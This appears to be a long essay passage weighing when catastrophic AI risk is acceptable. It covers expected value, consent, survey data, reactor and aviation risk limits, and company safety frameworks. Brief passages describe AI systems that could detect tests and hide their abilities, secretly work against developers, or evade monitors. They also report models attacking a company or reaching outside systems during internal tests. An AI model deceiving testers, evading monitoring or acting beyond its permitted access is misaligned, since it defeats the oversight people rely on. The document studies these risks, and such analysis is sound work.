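- Recklessness: however good a certain outcome is, and however tiny a probability, some finite prize is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
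- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be, maximizing expected value is reckless, because it means giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Buchak's rule, which lets a cautious person give less weight to unlikely prizes, doesn't avoid this. If that person squares the probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of 1 in 10^24, but they will still take the gamble if the prize is worth more than 10^24 times the certain outcome. Economic models also depend on whether value has a limit. Jones's planner is reckless with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, and timid with higher curvature, which puts a ceiling on utility and so makes some risks unacceptable however large the prize.

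Timidity also has strange implications. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of going ahead, in which case it saves 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number is no better. Suppose we then change the rescue so that, if it goes ahead, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. That is surely an improvement. We can repeat the change, each time saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the bad case. After 1,000 changes in total, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final version must be better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

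Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But any outcome can be divided into more detailed outcomes that are less likely. For example, if someone has a 50% chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and the probability of each might fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by giving almost no weight to the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but the repaired rule is timid.

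The most extreme arguments for and against new technologies depend on recklessness, the willingness to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss decide what we do. Häggström observes that, on Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives, even a 1-in-10^30 chance of extinction means losing trillions of lives on average. If we took that literally, it would be wrong to cross the street. The same estimates can justify building a machine that will almost certainly kill us. Suppose the machine is our only way to reach the stars, has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, and kills everyone if it fails. If success allowed 10^38 people to live, the machine would create 10^26 lives on average, vastly more than the eight billion it would probably end. Anyone who rejects the argument for the machine should be equally suspicious of the argument against crossing the street.

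Risks of several per cent don't raise this problem. In another of Häggström's examples, a taxi driver offers to jump over a canal bridge that has begun to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You can refuse without a theory of tiny probabilities. Similarly, a 5% risk of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths, even if we count only people alive today. Häggström puts the current risk from AI in the double digits, so his case against AI companies doesn't depend on Bostrom's enormous numbers.

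Their defenders don't need such numbers either. At a 5% risk, going ahead has the higher expected value if success would add more than a nineteenth of what catastrophe would take away. If success really is worth 35 times the status quo, a 5% risk is acceptable under every rule in the table above. Only maximin or an outright ban would forbid it.

Tiny probabilities can still matter to individuals who want to reduce a large risk. A safety researcher's work might lower the risk by only one in a billion, and Beckstead and Thomas's paradox makes it unclear how much weight such a small reduction deserves. A company deciding whether to release a system with a 5% risk can't appeal to this uncertainty, because its decision affects the full 5%.

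## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Häggström compares Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a powerful new model, to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The driver asks his passengers first, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks this difference gives Altman more reason for restraint, as do the unknown probability of disaster and the far larger stakes.

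It is doubtful that larger stakes alone make the gamble worse, since the possible benefits grow along with the possible harm, and a much longer life is worth far more to each passenger than five minutes. The lack of permission remains a problem even if the gamble is a good one. A patient may choose risky surgery that most people would refuse, because it is the patient's own life, but a developer who launches a dangerous system makes that choice for people who would have refused.

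### A veto for everyone

In medicine, informed consent means that the doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose argument Häggström summarises, sees a dilemma in extending this rule to projects that affect many people. If everybody has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to superintelligence, 8,000 people would veto it. But if people can't opt out, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, however many others agreed.

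Häggström thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, deliberate interference with the climate, which the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discussed in 2016. A country that sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could change the weather everywhere, and nobody could choose to live under the old climate. Superintelligence is similar because people who refuse to use it would still be exposed to it.

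A veto also favours whatever happens without the project. Someone dying of cancer might want to veto a delay in building superintelligence, just as a healthy person might want to veto the launch. One reply is that requiring consent protects people from what others do to them, and doesn't oblige anyone to build a machine that might save them. That reply works against a patient's demand that a company build superintelligence. It works less well if the company is willing and a government forbids it, because stopping a rescuer is harder to justify than declining to rescue.

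Hansson has suggested a weaker requirement elsewhere. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override a person's right if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but everybody gains from being able to travel. AI doesn't fit this pattern well, because a few companies impose the risk and most people impose nothing comparable in return. To meet Hansson's requirement, the companies would at least have to make sure that everyone shared in the benefits.

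### Substitutes for individual consent

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so in his reply to Bostrom he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and wrote that neither condition is met. He thinks developers need majority consent even if nothing goes wrong, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

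Democracies already let majorities impose small risks on minorities, for example when they set speed limits. A vote on superintelligence would be fairer than many such decisions in one respect, because if it caused a catastrophe, the people who voted for it would die along with those who voted against it, whereas a majority that puts a waste dump in somebody else's town escapes the harm. But children, nearly a third of humanity, couldn't vote, and they would lose the most years. A majority might also accept a risk that the minority reasonably finds appalling.

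Elected governments could decide on their citizens' behalf, and they can hire experts and question companies in ways that individual voters can't. However, voters in a general election choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once, so a victory is weak evidence that they approve of any particular risk. Also, about 96% of the people an American government would put at risk live outside the United States.

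A treaty could bring in other countries, but it raises Hansson's dilemma again at the level of states. Either every government must agree, which gives each one a veto, or some governments' citizens are exposed to the risk without a say. A veto prevents the project if countries need a treaty before they can build it, but lets the project continue if they need a treaty to stop it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it still isn't in force, because 44 named countries have to ratify it and several haven't.

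Compensation is a common remedy when a project harms people who didn't agree to it, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Developers would therefore have to pay in advance. At the value Jones puts on a life, compensating Americans alone for a 1% risk of death would cost more than a year of US GDP. The technology itself could be fair compensation for people who want it, as developers might argue, but not for people who would rather have neither the risk nor the benefits.

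### Justifying the risk to each person

On the contractualist view that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, even if people haven't actually consented to it. Contractualists compare the strongest objection each individual could make and don't add up different people's objections, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death.

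Risk makes it harder to assess a person's objection, because we can judge it by their prospects beforehand or by what finally happens to them. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging by prospects. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will probably die with the second vaccine, but it is the better bet for each child, so Frick thinks we can justify it to every one of them. If we knew in advance which 1,000 children it would fail, those children could reasonably object, and we should choose the first.

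Critics of this approach reply that somebody will almost certainly die in both cases, and it shouldn't matter so much whether we know the victims' names. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm someone, we should count that person's objection in full even if we can't yet identify them. Another worry is that Frick's approach might permit scientists to cure a common disease through lethal experiments on a few people chosen by lottery. Everyone's chance of survival might rise, yet the experiments seem clearly wrong. Frick agrees that they are wrong, and requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable when it happens. Once the lottery has picked the victims, they can object to the experiments.

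The table shows how extinction affects this dispute by comparing a 10% risk of death that each person faces independently with a 10% chance that everyone dies together.

| | Independent risks | Everyone dies together |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| Chance that anybody dies | practically 100% | 10% |
| Survivors if people die | about 7.2 billion | none |

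With independent risks, Reibetanz could object that 800 million people will almost certainly die so that others can live longer. This objection is much weaker when everyone shares the same fate, because nobody survives at the victims' expense and the chance of there being any victims is only 10%, the same as each person's own risk. So if we consider only fairness between people now alive, a 10% risk of extinction looks better than a gamble that is almost certain to kill a tenth of humanity.

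That conclusion is hard to accept, and it shows how much the comparison leaves out. If everyone dies, nobody is left to rebuild, have children, learn from the mistake or punish those responsible. Developers share the danger, as a taxi driver shares his passengers' danger, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they may also gain far more wealth and fame than anyone else if they succeed, so a gamble that is good for them isn't necessarily good for everyone else.

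A gamble can improve everyone's prospects and still end with everyone dead. If success brings 1,400 years of life, a launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone gives each person 700 years on average, compared with 40 without the launch. Frick's approach would seem to allow it if those were everyone's real prospects. But people value distant years differently, and the same launch would be a bad bet for someone who discounts future years at 3% a year.

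When people's interests conflict, refusing to add up objections can also have extreme results. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk today and ten years of safety work would reduce it to 3.5%. For most people, launching now adds 6.5 percentage points to their risk of being killed. For a patient with a year to live, waiting means almost certain death. If we compare only the largest objection on each side, the patient's is stronger, and we should expose eight billion people to the extra risk for the sake of one. A contractualist could avoid this by giving more weight to an objection to being killed than to an objection to not being saved. Frick himself thinks contractualism covers only part of morality, so the number of people at risk could count as well.

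### Do the old, the sick and the poor gain most?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and, if old or sick, may not live to see a safer version. The next table applies the formula from his first waiting model to people with different life expectancies, assuming that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

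| Years of life left without superintelligence | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | none | none |
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | about 13 years |

The true gap is wider, because the formula treats each person's risk of dying as constant over time. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose very little in the first few decades of waiting.

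Bostrom then brings in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is worse off. His example is giving away a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person would usually benefit more from the money, but even if a rich person would benefit just as much (perhaps they need a taxi home and have no cash), on this view it would be better to give it to the poor person. If the worse off count for more, and they gain from an early launch, the best date for humanity as a whole moves earlier.

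Bostrom argues that although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Their youth therefore doesn't give them a reason to prefer waiting. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in average remaining years is considerably smaller.

The argument depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority and the launch moves earlier, but if it is people who have lived only a few years so far, the young get priority, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for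 being younger. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, so this measure also favours an earlier launch there.

The strongest opposing case he considers is the "full cup" view that a life is complete at about seventy. This view favours a later launch partly because it makes centuries of extra life less valuable. It also means that the old have little left to lose, while the young are the worst off because they may die before seventy, which an early launch makes more likely.

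Bostrom replies that people who are attracted to the view that later years have little value are probably thinking of the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with old age. He sees no reason why their lives should stop being valuable at seventy if a superintelligence restored their health and their friends were still alive. This is a good reply to that view, but it is less effective against the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which he mentions in a footnote. Someone who holds the fair innings view can agree that an 80-year-old would enjoy another century and still think a child has a stronger claim to reach eighty.

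Bostrom's use of prioritarianism has a similar problem. He decides who is worse off by how people's lives would go without superintelligence. But if the launch fails, the people with the shortest lives in any outcome will be the children it kills. A prioritarian who judges people by how their lives actually turn out would give those children the most weight, which favours waiting for a safer system.

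The argument also assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. They matter here because new treatments can take years to reach the poor. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but large numbers of Africans did not receive them until about a decade later. If the benefits of superintelligence spread as slowly, many of the poor would bear the full risk of an early launch and die before the treatments arrived.

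### What people say when asked

Few surveys have put the trade between AI's benefits and a catastrophe to the public. The most direct one covered 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
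- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

These answers are much more cautious than a calculation based on lives or life-years. If we count the people who die while waiting, as Bostrom does, removing 4.5 percentage points of extinction risk justifies a delay of just under six years. In his simple model, 20 extra years of life alone would justify a 33% risk. Somebody with 40 years left who considered only their own life expectancy would refuse a 1% risk of death only if success added less than five months. So the half who refused must have been counting something else, such as other people's lives or future generations, unless they didn't believe in the benefits.

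Häggström guessed that most people would reject even a 1% risk in return for living to 1,000. The Australian result partly supports him, since about half refused when the prize was much smaller, but it also means he can't assume a solid majority would refuse. The result on delay is easier to overrate because, as Noetel describes the question, people were told how much safer AI would become but not how many might die waiting for its cures.

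The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the findings. Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop it, and 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to.

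Twenty-three percent of respondents called potential extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others may have misread the double negative. Among the respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

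In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 30% chose "never" and roughly a third wanted to wait for proof of safety, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The options didn't specify the probability of a catastrophe or the length of the wait, so the answers don't show what risk respondents would accept or how long they would wait to avoid it.

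A series of informal American polls in the LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys* suggests that dislike of the prize doesn't explain people's caution. Asked whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth", with the option of changing their minds, 66% said yes and 14% no. But only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it a bad one. If the two samples represent the same public, at least nine in ten of those who want endless youth do not favour building the technology that Bostrom expects to provide it. However, the two questions were in separate polls, so respondents may never have connected them. Each sample was also only a few hundred people, and the post doesn't name the polling company.

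The American results also conflict with what one would expect from Bostrom's distributional argument. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who wanted superhuman AI stopped or proven safe first were older than average, and 45% of them were 55 or over. The 16% who were happy for development to continue under current conditions were younger and mostly male, and 22% worked in technology. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe was the second most popular policy among households earning under $50,000, but it was not in the top three among those earning over $100,000.

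Bostrom's explanation for such a pattern is that what people say they want may differ from their narrow self-interest, because they disagree about the facts, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misjudge what would be good for them. That may be true, but it makes the argument much less useful to a developer. Caring about one's grandchildren isn't a mistake, and anyone who launches early for the sake of the old should have to explain why the old are among those most opposed.

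But both countries are rich, and together they have less than 5% of the world's population. These surveys didn't cover people in poorer countries, and Jones and Bostrom each give reasons to expect that those people would accept more risk.

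## What level of catastrophic risk has been called acceptable?

Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe. Experts have proposed limits far above and far below 1%, but for different events and over different periods.

### From 2% to one in 100 million

The best-known number comes from Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. By the formula G/(G + L), a parameter of 2% would mean that he regards the catastrophe as 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. Compton's three in a million implied a ratio of about 330,000.

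So Aaronson's original reason was curiosity. Häggström instead attributes to him the hope that AI will save us from other dangers, which better fits Aaronson's follow-up post of March 2023, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. There Aaronson complained that some readers had mistaken his limit for an estimate of the risk. He then estimated the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the race about as likely, or more so, to play a central part in saving humanity. If he is right, he has reason to accept more than the 2% he would risk for knowledge alone. But one reader of the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%.

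Hendrycks and his colleagues gave a far stricter figure, 0.001% per century, as an example of a negligible risk. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has suggested in interviews that the limit for extinction risk should be around one in 100 million per year. The table converts these and two earlier figures to a yearly risk. The last column assumes that a catastrophe kills all eight billion people.

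| Whose limit | As stated | Per year | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (an example) | 1% per company per month | 11% per company | about 900 million |
| Aaronson | 2%, once | 1 in 5,000, if spread over a century | 1.6 million |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.001% per century | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Kent, for colliders | 1 in 10^15 per year | 1 in 10^15 | under 0.00001 |

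Aaronson would accept 2,000 times as much risk over a century as Hendrycks and his colleagues would. He is still cautious compared with the economists, since Jones's lowest break-even risk is about 2%.

### What engineers accept for reactors and aircraft

People who want strict limits for AI often point to nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have expressed acceptable risk as a probability for decades. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. In practice, the commission's benchmarks are that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000 years.

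These benchmarks allow accidents to happen eventually. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors barely met them, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 0.4% a year, or 36% over a century. A country can survive such a release, so a limit that is tolerable for reactors would be far too high for a risk of extinction.

The commission's 0.1% goal applies to AI better than its benchmarks do. By Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything except AI is just under 0.1% a year. Under that goal, AI could add at most a thousandth of this risk, or about one in a million per year (0.01% per century). That is ten times what Hendrycks and his colleagues would allow and 1/200 of Aaronson's figure.

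Aviation regulators based their limit on catastrophic failures on accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited the probability of each to one in a billion per flight hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year is therefore allowed about a 1 in 3,300 chance of catastrophic system failure each year.

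### What 8,000 expected deaths leave out

A one-in-a-million risk of death is small for any one person, and Britain's safety regulator treats that level of yearly risk as broadly acceptable. But if an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

That figure is an average of an almost certain outcome in which nobody dies and a very unlikely one in which everybody does. It leaves out future generations, the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and any good the model does.

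### Why a limit for each model fails

Suppose regulators took Aaronson's 2% and applied it to every new model. As Häggström points out, if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as well. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n releases ends in catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)^n,

where q is the risk of each release. At 2% per release, this passes one half after 35 releases.

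| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.0035% | 0.01% |

The risks from successive releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every model built with current methods will turn against humans, and a 98% chance that none will. The first release then adds the whole 2% risk, and later ones add nothing. Real releases probably fall between this case and full independence. But developers keep making their models more capable, so the safe release of one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

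A limit per model is also easy to exploit, because a company that splits one big upgrade into ten small ones gets ten times the allowance. And it doesn't cover danger that arises before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, when OpenAI had not released the model.

The aviation regulators' method is better because they chose a total risk first and then divided it. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%. But somebody has to guess how many releases there will be and divide the allowance among rival companies and countries. If four companies each claim the full 2%, the total is nearly 8%. Setting a limit per year instead avoids the problem of split upgrades, but at 2% a year the total risk would also pass one half after 35 years.

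### Rules based on what a model can do

The rules that AI companies follow today don't work like this. The main European rules are in the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Druzin and colleagues complain that the act doesn't directly confront the risk of extinction. The code comes closer, since it requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

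Companies that sign the code may go ahead with a model only if they judge these risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves. For each risk, a company typically defines tiers of model capability, including at least one its model hasn't reached, and adds a safety margin. The criteria may include probability estimates, but the code doesn't require them and sets no maximum probability.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having done so. It then considers how likely and how large the remaining harm is, given its safeguards, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It estimates probabilities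 for several risks, but it names no probability that would stop a release.

OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Extinction falls into the same category, but it would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold, so one probability limit couldn't sensibly cover both. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, although this risk most worries people who fear extinction.

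Other companies have similar rules. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, all meant to keep risks at an acceptable level. These policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or stop.

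OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for its models. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Under the full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards are adequate once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group advises on whether that has happened, and the company's leaders can overrule it.

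So the thresholds determine when safeguards become necessary, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. The thresholds can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that its rules were out of date and began rewriting them after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In February, Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause.

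Companies prefer thresholds of this kind partly because they can test for them. They can check, for example, whether a model helps a novice with a known virus, but nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory, "capability-based" national rules.

Häggström objects that no finite number of tests can cover every situation that will arise in use, and that users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. He also thinks testing is circular, because a model clever enough to recognize a test could hide what it can do. Testers must therefore trust the model before they can trust the results. Researchers can reduce this problem by also studying how a model was trained and what happens inside it. But the objection is serious for loss of control, where the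 ability to deceive testers is part of the danger.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In other dangerous industries, companies often have to make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company starts with an overall claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

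On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called true safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, so the documents required for now may fall well short of a safety case.

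The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains how OpenAI wants the process to work:

- The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
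- If nobody answers an urgent safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The dissent report and the individual vetoes improve on a decision by the chief executive alone. But the reviewers all work for the company, and the guidelines set no maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so one reviewer might approve a run with a 1% risk while another would refuse a run with a risk of one in a million.

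The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines also applied only to training. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each step from training to internal use to public release. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether a model could secretly work against the company. It will assess the claims that training didn't reward such behaviour, that tough tests don't bring it out, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they lack the employee-level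 access Sam Altman had promised.

Apollo's four claims depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence. The safeguards have the same dependence problem. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past three of them, each of which fails once in a hundred attempts. The model succeeds one time in a million if the safeguards fail independently, but one time in a hundred if any model that can beat one can beat them all.

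In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for another kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures ability, and nobody knows how to convert it into a chance of catastrophe.

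None of these rules for AI, then, sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, while the reactor and aircraft standards do.

### Should regulators set a number?

A numerical limit would make it harder for a company to hide a large risk behind a vague phrase like "sufficiently minimized", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion. The public can reject a number, and regulators can add up numbers across models and companies, which they can't do with capability tiers.

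The main argument against a limit is that nobody could tell whether a company had met it. Developers would need about three million releases without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that each release has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but no such rates exist for an AI's motives.

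Even the engineers' calculations can underestimate the risk. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark of one per 10,000, which didn't apply to the reactors in Ukraine and Japan.

A limit could also encourage companies to produce whatever risk estimate they need to meet it. Fouchier's estimate for his own flu laboratory was millions of times lower than his critics'. An AI company that had to stay below one in 10 million could probably find assumptions that gave a low enough estimate, and a regulator might then feel obliged to approve the model.

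Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a model. This rightly prevents a company that can't measure the risk from treating its ignorance as permission to release the model. But a limit as low as one in 10 million would amount to a ban on powerful AI for the foreseeable future, because no known method could show that the risk is that low. Anyone who proposes such a limit should therefore be ready to defend a ban, including the harm it would do to people who are already ill.

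Risk estimates are more useful for refusing a model than for approving one. If a company's own researchers put the risk at 5% and the limit is 0.001%, the regulator can refuse the model without a precise estimate, because the researchers would have to be overestimating the risk by a factor of 5,000 for the model to meet the limit. An estimate below the limit deserves less trust, because the safety case behind it may contain a mistake.

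Regulators could also set numerical limits for things they can test, such as how often a monitor misses deliberate sabotage. A monitor that misses one attempt in 20 can reduce the risk from sabotage by at most a factor of 20. To get from Aaronson's 2% to the 0.001% that Hendrycks and his colleagues want, the other safeguards would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

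## How do AI developers justify going ahead, and what do critics answer?

The leading AI companies' safety rules set no maximum probability of catastrophe, but some of their leaders have given odds in public. In March 2024, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%, and said that the likely good outcome outweighed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Sam Altman of OpenAI gave no number in a January 2023 interview, but said the good case was so good that describing it makes you sound crazy, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

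All three went on building AI, because they expect it to do immense good and because they think somebody else would build it anyway.

### The promised benefits

The investor Marc Andreessen made an early and extreme case for speed in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He counts the deaths caused by delay but leaves out the risk from AI itself. If AI might also kill everyone, a slower start can save more lives than it loses.

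Amodei makes a similar appeal but acknowledges the risk. According to madplay's summary in *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an ideal civilization that handles the dangers well and makes large advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. He thought human lifespans might double. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

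Jones's model roughly tests whether benefits like these could justify odds like Amodei's. If things going "really badly" means extinction and the curvature of utility is 2, a 25% risk is worth taking only if AI makes people live much longer as well as richer. Even then, waiting may be better if safety work is making steady progress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that developers can change the risk of disaster by how they train, test and restrain their AI systems. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

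He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and the models of waiting allow for that. Forecasts can allow for it too, and someone who puts the risk at 10% has usually already guessed how careful developers will be. A developer who could make the risk very small, but probably won't get the time or cooperation to do it, still has a large risk to justify.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody can build AI safely. That condition is very weak, because a person can be sure that safe AI is possible and still expect a 25% chance of disaster. OpenAI has made a similar promise, that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. But OpenAI will have to decide whether to build it without knowing whether people would keep control, and it hasn't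 said what chance of losing control would be too high.

### "Someone else will build it, and less safely"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If its arrival is inevitable, the alternative to Anthropic building powerful AI is that someone else builds it.

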